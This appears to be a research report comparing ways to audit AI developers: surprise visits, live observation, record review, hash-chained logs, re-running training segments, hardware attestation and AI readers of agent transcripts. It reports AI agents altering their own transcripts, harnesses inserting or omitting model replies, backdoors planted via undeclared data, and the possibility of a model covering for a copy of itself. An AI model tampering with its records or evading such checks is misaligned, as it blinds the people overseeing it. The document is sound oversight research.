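An inspector could therefore have compared the mine with the required book, found that they agreed, and been reassured, even though managers had influenced both. Combining live observation with record review helps much less if the same people control what the auditor sees and reads.

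Inspectors found many violations at the mine despite the concealment. They issued 460 ordinary citations there in 2009, and in that fiscal year the mine received more orders for a particularly negligent class of violation than any other coal mine in the country. Even the required book showed that one conveyor belt needed cleaning and a coating of rock dust, which stops coal dust from burning, on 15 shifts in a row, and nobody corrected it. Better detection might not have saved the miners without stronger enforcement.

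MSHA also had a reason to stress the operator's deceit, because it was explaining a disaster at a mine it had inspected for years. But the central part of its account is hard to dismiss, because a jury convicted the company's head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings and of ordering a miner to dispose of documents.

### Self-censorship at AI developers

Neither of the two embedded assessments at AI developers so far could show how staff behave when no auditor is there. METR's pilot at Anthropic tested monitoring software, and the investigation at OpenAI studied what AI agents had already done. Any answer to this question therefore has to rely on evidence from other industries and on reasoning about what developers' staff might want to hide.

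Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of an auditor or move sensitive discussions to channels the auditor cannot see. They mention psychological, organisational and legal reasons why staff might withhold or alter information. An engineer might worry about looking disloyal, for example, or about a manager's reaction. The worry that a court could force disclosure is realistic, since a US federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

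Suppose an engineer would normally write in the team's chat that a model should not launch until someone has dealt with the unread alerts. If an auditor has joined the chat, the engineer may phone a colleague instead. The auditor misses the warning, and so does anyone who reviews the chat a year later. Live observation can therefore leave gaps in the records that a later review depends on. It could also make the company less safe, if colleagues who would have acted on the message never hear the warning.

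One remedy is for the auditor to read messages from before the company agreed to the audit, because staff wrote them without an auditor in mind. The auditor could also check whether staff posted much less in a channel after the auditor joined it. Developers may resist giving such access because internal chats, as Charnock and colleagues point out, mix safety matters with personal information and commercial strategy.

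An auditor's presence can lead staff to disclose problems as well as hide them, because some will tell an auditor more than they have told their managers. A lack of complaints is hard to interpret. The Upper Big Branch mine went almost four years without a complaint, even though it was dangerous.

### Is a surprise worth the trouble?

The timing of an audit can favour the developer even if no employee hides anything. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may commission an occasional audit when it expects good results, and that a predictable schedule gives the developer time to select documents and influence how staff behave. Unannounced checks would give more confidence that the auditor is seeing normal conditions. They could also test whether the findings of a scheduled visit still hold a month later.

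The possibility of a check on any day might improve the work permanently as well. Zou's results suggest that predictable checks are poor at this, because pollution fell only on the monitored days. Some evidence from hospitals suggests that outside scrutiny does lasting good. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviews 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 found positive effects of accreditation and five did not. But several of these studies compare hospitals by how well they complied, and well-run hospitals may be better at both compliance and medicine.

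Besides the trouble of vetting and equipping auditors, Charnock and colleagues point to the burden of making staff available at short notice. They think developers may be less willing to accept surprise visits voluntarily.

Most of these obstacles concern who the auditor is rather than when they come, so a developer could deal with them beforehand. States approve individual IAEA inspectors in advance, and the agency can still inspect at short notice. A developer could similarly vet a small group of auditors and keep laptops ready for them. Interrupting a large training run would still be expensive, but having an auditor sit beside a reviewer for a night would not. Surprise audits therefore cost least when they cover routine human work, which is also where people can improve their behaviour most quickly if they know an auditor is coming.

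Keeping the visit secret would be harder. Somebody has to let the auditor into the building, and the front desk could warn the reviewers before the auditor reaches them, much as the guards called ahead to the foremen. The developer could limit advance knowledge to one person outside the team under review. The auditor could also check for leaks afterwards by seeing whether the reviewers' reading times rose shortly before the auditor walked in.

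### Does a resident auditor still need surprise?

Charnock and colleagues treat unannounced checks as one way to time audits when auditors cannot yet be present continuously. If an auditor already works in the building, there is no visit to announce, but staff still know whether the auditor is at their desk, in another team's meeting or at home.

Zou found no pollution gap at sites with daily monitoring, but a resident auditor who can watch five of the desk's 21 weekly shifts is closer to a monitor that runs every sixth day. If reviewers can predict which five shifts the auditor will attend, they can be careless on the other 16.

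In each of the five full quarters before the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, MSHA spent about 265 to 530 hours there on regular inspections, and it made 40 spot inspections over the same period. Inspectors still seldom saw the mine as it normally ran, because people in the section they were about to visit were warned first.

Staff may eventually get used to a resident auditor. The hand-hygiene literature lists habituation among the ways to limit reactivity. A reviewer who has stopped noticing the auditor may go back to closing alerts after a glance, which would make the observation more accurate. Habituation is less likely to work on a manager who is hiding something, because that manager has good reason to keep track of where the auditor is.

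Having an auditor continuously on site therefore makes surprise checks easier, but doesn't replace them. The auditor has already been vetted and has a laptop, so a random check only requires picking a shift at random and walking over to observe it. With read access to the transcript server, the auditor could even follow a shift from another room. Reviewers would know that any shift might be checked, but not which ones.

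### What staff can stage by tomorrow

The table gives a rough judgement of how much staff could change at the alert desk if managers learned of a visit one day ahead.

| Evidence | What a day's notice allows | What might reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| How carefully reviewers read | Almost any improvement, for as long as the visit lasts | Reading times before and after the visit |
| Who is on shift | Borrowing the best people from other teams | Rotas and logins from earlier months |
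| Monitoring settings | Often a complete change within minutes | The history of changes to the settings |
| What staff say in interviews | Rehearsal, or pressure to keep quiet | Messages from before the audit |
| Months of records in several separate systems | Very little that would stay consistent | Comparison of one system with another |

On a short visit, the auditor should therefore begin with whatever can change fastest. The auditor can go straight to the desk, save a copy of the current settings and leave the older records for the afternoon. If the visit can't be a surprise, the auditor should rely more on the older records.

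Arriving unannounced doesn't help auditors detect deception that the company has prepared long in advance. McKesson & Robbins kept its forged papers in order all year, so auditors would have found them that way even on a surprise visit.

Records that nobody at the company thinks of as evidence may be the hardest evidence to stage. On the day of the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, an examiner was due to do the weekly check of the ventilation behind the coal face, which required a gas detector. Investigators later found that nobody had switched the detector on since 18 March.

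## Which method has found more where they have been compared?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of live observation, random inspection and record review at an AI developer. METR used two methods at Anthropic, but it used them to look for different faults, so its findings can't show which works better. Outside AI, in cases such as hospital accreditation and the FAA's inspections of Boeing, other differences make it hard to compare the methods fairly.

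The best comparisons come from clinical trials, where researchers have randomly assigned hospitals to more or less checking.

### How a sponsor checks on hospitals

A large clinical trial may involve more than a hundred hospitals. The organisation that runs the trial, called the sponsor, relies on hospital staff to obtain patients' consent, enrol only eligible patients, follow the trial's written plan (the protocol) and report serious adverse events, such as an unexpected stay in hospital. Staff copy data from patients' medical records onto forms and send them to a central office.

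In central monitoring, the office searches the forms for gaps and odd patterns. In on-site monitoring, a monitor travels to the hospital, compares the forms with the medical records, reads the consent papers and sometimes inspects the pharmacy. A visiting monitor spends much of the time reading records, and none of the studies below measured what monitors learn by watching staff treat patients. The studies mainly show whether it is worth travelling to see the original records, and how many of them to read.

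*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 Cochrane review of such comparisons, found only eight studies that met its criteria. Three of the largest assigned hospitals at random to different amounts of checking. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports on ADAMON, which covered 213 sites in 11 trials. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022) reports the results of OPTIMON, a similar French study with 83 sites. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) compared 196 sites within START, an international HIV trial.

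| Study | More checking | Less checking | What the figures count | With more checking | With less checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Monitors check all data for every patient | About half as many visits, with a sample of patients and key data | Patients with a major error still uncorrected | 64.2% | 59.2% |
| OPTIMON | Monitors check everything on site | Visits in proportion to the trial's risk | Patients with a major error still uncorrected | 34% | 40% |
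| START | Yearly visits plus central and local checks | Central and local checks only | Patients with a major error that somebody found | 6.4% | 3.8% |

The figures from ADAMON and OPTIMON measure how many errors survived, while those from START measure how much the checks found.

### Twice the visits for about the same result

ADAMON has the strongest design because it measured the problems that remained after monitoring. Under the reduced scheme, monitors in intermediate-risk trials first visited each hospital after it had enrolled one or two patients and judged whether it had noticeable problems. On later visits, they checked every patient's consent but could limit checks of other key data to half the patients at hospitals with problems and a fifth at those without. In low-risk trials, monitors visited each hospital once. Independent auditors, usually in pairs, then examined the files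 of 1,618 patients without knowing how closely monitors had checked each hospital.

The auditors found major errors for 62 per cent of patients, although the researchers had expected 5 to 10 per cent. After allowing for differences between trials and hospitals, Brosteanu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two schemes. Their results don't rule out a benefit from full checking of up to about eight percentage points, but full checking took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

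Brosteanu and colleagues had designed the reduced scheme themselves, so they had a stake in its success. This is less worrying because the auditors did not know which hospital got which scheme.

Many of the errors could not be corrected afterwards. If a doctor enrols a patient without doing a required blood test, a monitor who finds this a month later can only record it. Hospitals didn't make fewer errors with later patients, so the visits do not seem to have taught staff to work more carefully. In some trials, sponsors also responded weakly to their monitors' reports.

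Full checking found more errors. Monitors reported problems in 62 per cent of patients under the full scheme and 33 per cent under the reduced one, mainly because the reduced scheme left most patients unchecked. Among the patients monitors checked, the rates were almost equal, at 62 and 64 per cent. The smaller sample therefore gave nearly the same picture of the hospitals' work. That matters a good deal to an auditor, who has to report how well a safeguard works and usually doesn't have to correct each failure.

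Reduced checking was worse for some individual patients. Auditors identified 290 serious adverse events that hospitals had reported late or not at all. Hospitals had never reported 31 per cent of these events under reduced checking, compared with 18 per cent under full checking. Full checking apparently prompted some hospitals to report events they would otherwise have left out.

OPTIMON was less reassuring, because it did not establish that reduced checking was good enough. Its researchers had decided in advance to accept reduced checking if it was at most 11 per cent worse. They estimated that it was 8 per cent worse, but the true figure could have been as high as 22 per cent. Twelve per cent of patients under reduced checking had a major problem with eligibility, twice the share under full checking. Consent problems were less common under reduced checking, affecting 7 per cent of patients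 instead of 10. The reduced scheme included a remote check of signatures on a specially designed form, which may well explain this difference.

Cochrane combined the two studies and is "moderately certain" that the lighter approach is no worse. That seems slightly generous because, although the combined estimate is close to no difference, its confidence interval runs from about a fifth fewer patients with a major error to a third more.

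### What central checks missed

START shows more directly what visits add. All the hospitals received central monitoring, and their own staff checked records twice a year. Half of the hospitals, chosen at random, also received yearly visits, 469 in total. Random assignment should have made errors about equally common in both groups. If it did, at least four in ten errors at the hospitals without visits went undiscovered. The share may be higher, because the visitors probably missed some errors too and nobody audited the hospitals independently.

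The largest relative difference was in eligibility. At hospitals with visits, checks found 12 patients who should not have been in the trial or whose eligibility was in doubt, compared with one at the others. They also found 34 patients for whom staff had reported a severe health event or unplanned hospital stay more than six months late, compared with 19. A central office can't easily notice an event that the hospital never reported, so somebody has to read the patient's medical record, which the hospital keeps for another purpose. An auditor who compares an alert log with the computing system's list of agent runs is using the same kind of independent record.

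Most of the problems in both groups concerned consent, and the most common was a missing signature page. The trial's coordinating centres followed these up and found nobody who had joined the trial without proper consent. Wyman Engen and colleagues found no fraud or altered data in either group and judged that the visits had limited value to the trial. The visits cost just over $2 million, or roughly $37,000 for each additional patient with a known error.

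Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, also found many errors that central monitoring had missed. Their study, TEMPER, covered three large cancer trials. Central offices commonly choose which hospitals to visit using warning signs, called triggers, such as missing forms or slow answers to questions. TEMPER paired 42 hospitals that had set off several triggers with 42 similar ones that had set off few or none, and monitors visited both groups.

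The monitors found at least one new major or critical problem at 37 of the 42 suspicious hospitals and at 34 of the 42 that had looked fine from the central office. But over 70 per cent of the problems concerned consent, and most of those arose because staff had not asked patients to sign an updated form after a change in the safety information. Some of the others were more serious, including unreported adverse events and trial outcomes.

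Even so, Stenning and colleagues found nothing that would have undermined the results of any of the three trials. Cochrane similarly concludes that visits in START caught errors that other checks missed, but none that seriously affected patients' safety or the validity of the results.

Routine visits elsewhere found a similar mix of problems. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports 2,961 findings from 214 visits by monitors in Basel. About 46 per cent were administrative, 49 per cent concerned patients' rights, and under 5 per cent concerned anything else. The monitors worried that they might miss systematic errors because they visited so rarely.

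### Choosing where to look, and looking from afar

TEMPER mainly tested targeted selection, which did poorly on the study's main measure. The difference between 37 and 34 hospitals could easily be due to chance. Before the first analysis, a committee that did not know which visits were to suspicious hospitals had recommended a second count that left out the updated consent forms. On that count, monitors found serious problems at 36 of the suspicious hospitals and 25 of the others, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The triggers were therefore somewhat informative, but less so than the people who used them had assumed.

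Individual triggers were weaker still. Slow answers to questions, known departures from the protocol and central staff's general sense that something was wrong each had a modest link with problems on site. A backlog of missing forms, a popular trigger, had no clear link. Warning signs that look sensible can be poor guides, so an auditor who wants to visit only the AI teams with the strangest logs should first test whether strange logs predict real lapses.

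Better statistics may help in choosing which hospitals to visit. In a smaller study that Klatte describes, statisticians picked 12 hospitals based on their data, and regional staff picked nine others where they thought a visit would help most. Monitors found serious problems at 11 of the statisticians' 12 choices and at two of the nine. The difference is large, but the study involved only 21 hospitals and had been published only as an abstract. When Klatte combined it with TEMPER, the estimate favoured triggered visits but was too imprecise to rule out the opposite. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, credits central statistical checks with improving several measures of data quality.

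Monitors may not need to travel to read the original records. In a pilot study at five sites, monitors opened patients' records over a secure connection and telephoned hospital staff when they had questions. They could confirm over 99 per cent of the data values. The pilot covered only 32 patients and did not test whether remote monitors notice everything a visitor would. Still, it suggests that much of the advantage of a visit comes from access to the original records. An auditor with read access to a developer's transcript server might get much of that advantage without working on site.

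A count of errors leaves out other benefits of visits. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* notes that visits allow monitors to train staff, inspect facilities and build rapport.

### When the auditor has a reason to lie

The monitors in these studies had little reason to hide what they found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with auditors who did have a reason. These private auditors measured pollution from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, and each plant ordinarily chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, while the true level was typically higher.

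For two years, the researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people repeat a random sample of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false pass. The plants also cut their pollution in response.

The auditors did the same task in both groups, so the experiment is mostly evidence about the effect of independence. Visiting the plant was almost worthless when the auditor's income depended on a client who wanted a passing result. Any comparison of methods at AI developers would have to keep the auditors' independence constant. If a company picked and paid the people who watched its alert desk, while a foundation paid the people who read its logs, the log reviewers might report more lapses because they were freer to report them.

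However, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of independence from the effect of method, because the researchers introduced the repeated measurements together with the new payment and assignment. The repeated measurements are a form of re-performance, applied to the auditor instead of the plant. An auditor who expected a re-check had reason to be honest no matter who paid. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either changing who pays or adding random re-checks would be enough alone.

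### Why tips lead the fraud statistics

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveys its members about frauds they have investigated, and its *Report to the Nations* seems to rank the methods directly. In edition after edition, tips are by far the most common way that frauds first come to light. Internal audit comes well behind, and document examination and external audit each account for a small share.

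These shares don't measure how good each method is at finding fraud, partly because each case is counted only under the method that found it first. Suppose that reviewers at an alert desk commit 40 lapses in a quarter, and colleagues report 20 of them within days. At the end of the quarter, an audit that catches nine lapses in ten finds 18 of the remaining 20. Tips from colleagues would then account for 53 per cent of the discovered lapses and the audit for 47 per cent, even though the audit was much better at finding lapses.

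The methods also differ in effort, since employees can report a suspicion on any day, while an external auditor may come once a year and look mainly for errors in the accounts. The methods overlap too, because a tip often leads someone to examine the documents that prove the fraud. And the survey can include only frauds that somebody discovered, so a kind of fraud that escapes every method doesn't lower any method's share.

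The statistics do support the more modest conclusion that insiders often know about misconduct before any auditor does. An audit loses a useful source of information if staff have no safe way to talk to the auditor.

### How much applies to AI developers?

The finding that missed errors did little harm probably applies least to AI developers. In a randomised trial, careless errors tend to affect both treatment groups alike, so they make the comparison less precise without favouring either side. Brosteanu and colleagues cite research suggesting that large trials can give reliable results despite such errors, as long as nothing biases the comparison. Unread alerts do not cancel out like this, because one may matter more than all the rest.

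ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials, because the reduced scheme requires nearly as much checking for them as the full one. A developer's monitoring of its most capable internal agents is probably comparable to a high-risk trial. The study therefore supports lighter checks much more for routine safeguards than for the few whose failure could be catastrophic.

Record review should work better at AI developers than in hospitals, because software can log every action an agent takes as it happens. A clinical trial's central office sees what nurses typed into forms. With automatic logs, an auditor can compare complete lists of actions instead of visiting to read a few files. As with the Hugging Face transcripts, this advantage depends on the logs being complete and unaltered.

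Developers change their systems much faster than trials change their protocols. ADAMON's auditors could arrive near the end of a trial and still judge the work by much the same rules it had started under, but an auditor at a developer often couldn't. Triggers would also need frequent retesting, and TEMPER's triggers were weak even in trials that ran for years. This suggests that small, frequent checks would work better than one thorough annual review, though none of the trial studies tested this.

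Qualified auditors are scarce, but a few could cover more teams if, as ADAMON suggests, a sample shows how common lapses are almost as well as a complete check. However, the hospital auditors and monitors disagreed even though they had detailed manuals. Among 970 patients for whom monitors had found no fault with the consent process, auditors found a fault in 76 cases. People who judge whether somebody read an agent's transcript properly have no such manual, so they will probably disagree more often.

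The evidence from clinical trials also concerns carelessness far more than deceit. START found no fraud, and none of these studies tested how well visits or central checks catch a hospital determined to cheat. Among the experiments here, only the Gujarat experiment dealt with systematic false reporting, in that case by the auditors.

A developer could run a better comparison itself. It could randomly assign half of the alert desk's 273 shifts in a quarter to record review alone and the other half to record review plus live observation. Somebody outside the desk would plant a few test alerts before each shift, so that the number of lapses in handling them would be known. Auditors who did not know which shifts had been observed would then re-check a random sample of ordinary alerts from both halves. The design has a weakness because reviewers would work both kinds of shift. If being watched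 on Monday made someone more careful on Tuesday, the experiment would understate what observation adds.

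## Can records be made hard to falsify?

Live observation only helps when people do the work, and AI agents do a growing share of it at AI developers. Charnock and colleagues note that the companies increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. Agents work too fast for an observer to follow, but each one leaves a transcript, which is usually far more detailed than a human engineer's notes.

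For this kind of work, live observation means reading the transcript while the agent is still adding to it. An auditor who does this can ask staff to stop the agent. Otherwise, the main difference from reading the transcript a month later is that a person or an agent could have altered it by then, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case. Making later changes detectable would therefore remove much of the advantage of reading it live.

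### Chaining the entries together

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. The logging software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so it depends on all earlier entries too. The company regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the auditor. To check the log later, the auditor recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with those the company handed over.

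The three-entry log below records how many seconds reviewers kept each transcript open. A toy rule, simple enough to check by hand, produces each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the seconds, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 500.

| Entry | Seconds open | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 2 to 200 seconds |
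|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 740 | 740 |
| 2 | 0 | 940 | 140 |
| 3 | 180 | 320 | 520 |

That evening, the company gives the auditor the log's final fingerprint, 320. A month later, a manager who wants to hide the unread alert changes the 0 to 200. If the manager leaves the old fingerprints in place, the auditor calculates 140 for the second entry but finds 940 in the log, which shows where the chain breaks. If the manager recomputes the later fingerprints, the log is consistent again, but it now ends in 520 instead of the 320 the auditor holds.

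The toy rule is easy to beat because the manager could also change the third entry to 980 seconds, which would make the chain end in 320 again. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has more than 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change.

The lodged fingerprint is essential. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log for AI agents' permissions that numbers and chains its rows in this way, and notes that if someone with enough access rewrites the whole table, only a fingerprint held elsewhere can reveal it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders still have to trust a company that keeps its own tamper-evident log. If the company lodges a fingerprint only once a day, a manager can change that day's entries without leaving a trace, as long as the change is made before the fingerprint is lodged.

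*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain that also uses a secret key. Entries were altered, deleted, reordered or forged in 500 trials, and the check detected every case. This is good evidence that the software works, but the simulated attacker did not know the key, which a company that runs its own log would normally have.

Lodging a log's hashes reveals no confidential text, so a developer could do it every hour. If the developer arranges the hashes in a tree, the auditor can confirm that one alert out of 10,000 was in the log when its hashes were lodged by checking about 14 hashes instead of recomputing the whole chain. The auditor can therefore fix the list of alerts before drawing the random sample of 300, while the records stay with the developer.

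The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to early work on digital time-stamping and notes that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' security certificates, uses it across the internet.

### A chain can protect a false record

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed the entries since the company lodged the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. A hash chain would not have exposed McKesson & Robbins's forged invoices, for example, because they were already false when they were recorded.

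Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain would reveal false records written by an agent's harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the transcript. They gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own record, then made the harness write a false record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

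Records can also be incomplete without anybody falsifying them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs in one of Dai and colleagues' sets, and a reader would see no gap in the transcripts.

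*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a more general point by comparing two versions of the same month. In the first, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, and so are their signatures and hashes. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell the two months apart, and so can't confirm that every email had approval.

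The auditor needs a record that the agent does not write. In an example that Zhao and colleagues invented for teaching, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth without approval, because a person might have used the same account. The claim that the agent sent no email without approval is easier to refute than to confirm. One authenticated email and a complete approval log with no approval for it would refute the claim, while confirming it takes independent records that would show any violation.

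Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind, a ledger that their test environment kept outside the harness. It recorded the processes that ran and what passed between the harness and the model. They then checked the ledger and the transcript against each other, using rules they had fixed before the records existed. This check found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Such ledgers seem to be rare. In an audit of 16 agent frameworks, Dai and colleagues found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

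A developer could set up such a ledger fairly easily, since every message to a model passes through the developer's servers. Deciding who controls it is harder. A ledger kept by the team that runs the servers can expose another team's careless or dishonest record. But both teams report to the same management, so the ledger would offer less protection against a company that wanted to deceive its auditor. To guard against that, an outsider could hold the ledger's fingerprints or keep the ledger itself.

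### Running part of the training again

Auditors can test some records by re-performance, which means repeating the computation that produced them. Suppose a developer claims to have removed texts about biological weapons from a model's training data. The auditor can read the list of data but has to trust that the developer used that list. Repeating the whole training run could test this, but would cost as much as the original.

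Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed repeating only parts of it, so that governments could check whether large training runs follow agreed rules. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out and tested a version of the idea. Both built on an earlier method called proof-of-learning. The procedure is roughly as follows:

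1. The developer commits to the training data and their order before training, for instance by lodging a hash of them.
2. During training, it regularly saves the model's state, called a checkpoint.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some of the segments between checkpoints, at random or because they look suspicious.
4. The auditor starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each segment and repeats the training steps with the declared data.
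5. The auditor compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved at the end of the segment.

The two results will rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and different chips add numbers in different orders. Comparing hashes would therefore produce a mismatch even for an honest developer, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that such a mismatch "proves nothing". Choi and colleagues instead divide the distance between the two end states by the average distance that the two runs moved the model. If both runs moved it by 50 units and ended half a unit apart, the error is 1 per cent.

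The auditor then has to set a limit on error that is loose enough to accept honest work but strict enough to leave a dishonest developer little room to cheat. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a malicious company might hide small but harmful changes in the noise. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which deals with AI workflows more generally, the parties fix the measure and the limit when they commit the record, so neither can adjust them to suit the result.

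Choi and colleagues also make it hard to invent a harmless dataset after training. The developer must derive the order of the data and the model's random starting point from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the dataset then scrambles the order, so the checkpoints no longer match it. Another test needs less computing and relies on models doing unusually well on text they have just seen. The auditor can check whether the model trained on the declared data by testing each checkpoint on 1 per cent of it. The new tests need about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training.

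The low-compute test can't reveal undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. In experiments with a small language model, re-running a segment of training did reveal such data, even when it made up only 5 per cent of the segment. But this method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, which can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. This is a serious gap, since a model can learn to cheat in a badly designed reinforcement-learning environment.

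### What researchers had built by 2026

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the same basic method to scientific work. The researcher commits checkpoints to a shared ledger before a random draw decides which segments the checker will repeat. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the checker repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, the same formula as for unread alerts. If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, repeating 29 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

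Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabricated runs from statistics alone, but none of their detectors could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that replayed genuine statistics. Only repeating the computation exposed the fabrication. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), far fewer than a commercial language model has, so the results support the logic of the method more than its practicality at a developer.

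Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of tolerance in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that performs every addition in a fixed order. Anyone can repeat a step of the model's main training phase on a single ordinary computer and get a result that is identical down to the last bit, so an auditor can reject any difference.

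Training ran about five times slower than with optimised software. Gensyn reports these results on its own system, and it published all the training data, which a leading developer would be unlikely to do. Shavit suggested that a developer and an auditor could instead repeat segments of the training on a disconnected group of computers that both trust, so that the auditor never sees the raw data.

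Exact repetition may not always be so expensive. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Google DeepMind used "fully deterministic" infrastructure to train its first Gemini model. Such a system gives the same result every time on the same machines, but an auditor with different chips might get a different result.

A finished model's output seems easier to check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that an auditor can reproduce the output exactly, without slowing the original system, if the company records details such as the type of chip and the exact model. The method fails if the software uses certain operations whose order varies. Checking a small random sample would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors running continuously, however much text the company's models produce.

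An auditor could expose false transcripts by giving the model the recorded input and checking whether it produces the recorded reply. The model would not reproduce a sentence that the harness had invented. The auditor would still need access to the model, which OpenAI had deactivated before the Hugging Face investigation. This check also could not find a reply that the harness had left out.

Re-running declared training has a similar limit. A developer could pass every test on one model while training another in secret, and Shavit acknowledges that disclosing hashed training records would not rule this out.

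### Hardware that vouches for the program

Secure hardware could show which program ran. In hardware attestation, a chip computes a hash of the program it loads and signs the hash with a secret key stored inside the chip. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved program. A developer could use this to show that the servers running its internal agents had loaded the agreed monitoring software, rather than a version with some alerts switched off.

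Attestation is vulnerable because the developer owns the chip. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but that most such attacks leave damage an inspector could find. He therefore combines attestation with physical inspection of randomly chosen chips. He also wants a register of who owns which chips, because an auditor can't use attestation to check a machine they don't know about.

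Hard-to-falsify records of AI training are still mostly a plan. Shavit's paper proposes a design with open problems, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* lists hardware attestation as a direction for research. Brundage and colleagues consider their highest assurance level, which includes hardware checks, not yet feasible. Even perfect attestation would show only that the right program ran. It would not show, for example, whether anyone read the alerts from monitoring software.

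### AI systems as readers

Protected records are useful only if somebody reads them, and AI agents write far more than people can read. AI systems can read every transcript instead of a sample, and they can check things that a simple program can't, such as whether an agent's explanation matches what it did. But Charnock and colleagues call the AI agents that did much of the analysis in the Hugging Face investigation "often-unreliable".

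Dai and colleagues measured how well AI models from three companies read transcripts of coding agents. The models had to name the fault that the agent was working on and judge whether anyone had altered the transcript. For the second task, the researchers made one careful change to each of 115 transcripts. Human readers did similar tasks on a smaller scale, and a majority vote decided their answer.

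| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at understanding what a record described but poor at judging whether to believe it. Gemini noticed the most alterations, but only because it suspected so many records, including two in five of the unaltered ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words. Between 4 and 15 per cent of the passages they quoted were not in the material.

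If Sonnet's rates held for 1,300 transcripts of which 96 were false, as in the Hugging Face case, it would correctly flag about 47 and wrongly flag about 60, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce more wrong flags than correct ones. An auditor could follow up all 107 flags by hand, but would still miss about half of the false transcripts. The rates could well differ in practice, since the tampering that METR found was more obvious than Dai and colleagues' alterations.

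Whether an AI system catches a falsified record also depends on how the question is worded. When Dai and colleagues asked Sonnet whether each record was faithful, it flagged all 14 that contained an invented sentence, but when they asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14. An auditor who asks an AI system for a summary should therefore ask separately whether the record is believable. Asking directly didn't help when replies were missing, because neither of the two models tested could tell those records from honest ones. Comparing the transcript with an independent ledger is a far better way to find missing replies than asking a more capable reader.

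If an auditor relies on the audited company's own model, the company could also, in principle, have trained it to overlook certain things. The model may also share blind spots with the agents whose transcripts it reads, or be lenient towards them. Dai and colleagues' results offer a little reassurance about simple misunderstanding. Sonnet identified the fault in 91 per cent of runs by agents based on Sonnet itself and in 88 per cent of runs by agents based on an OpenAI model, and the rate for DeepSeek's model fell by a similar amount between the same two sets. But those agents had no misconduct to conceal, so the comparison can't show whether a model would report misconduct by a copy of itself.

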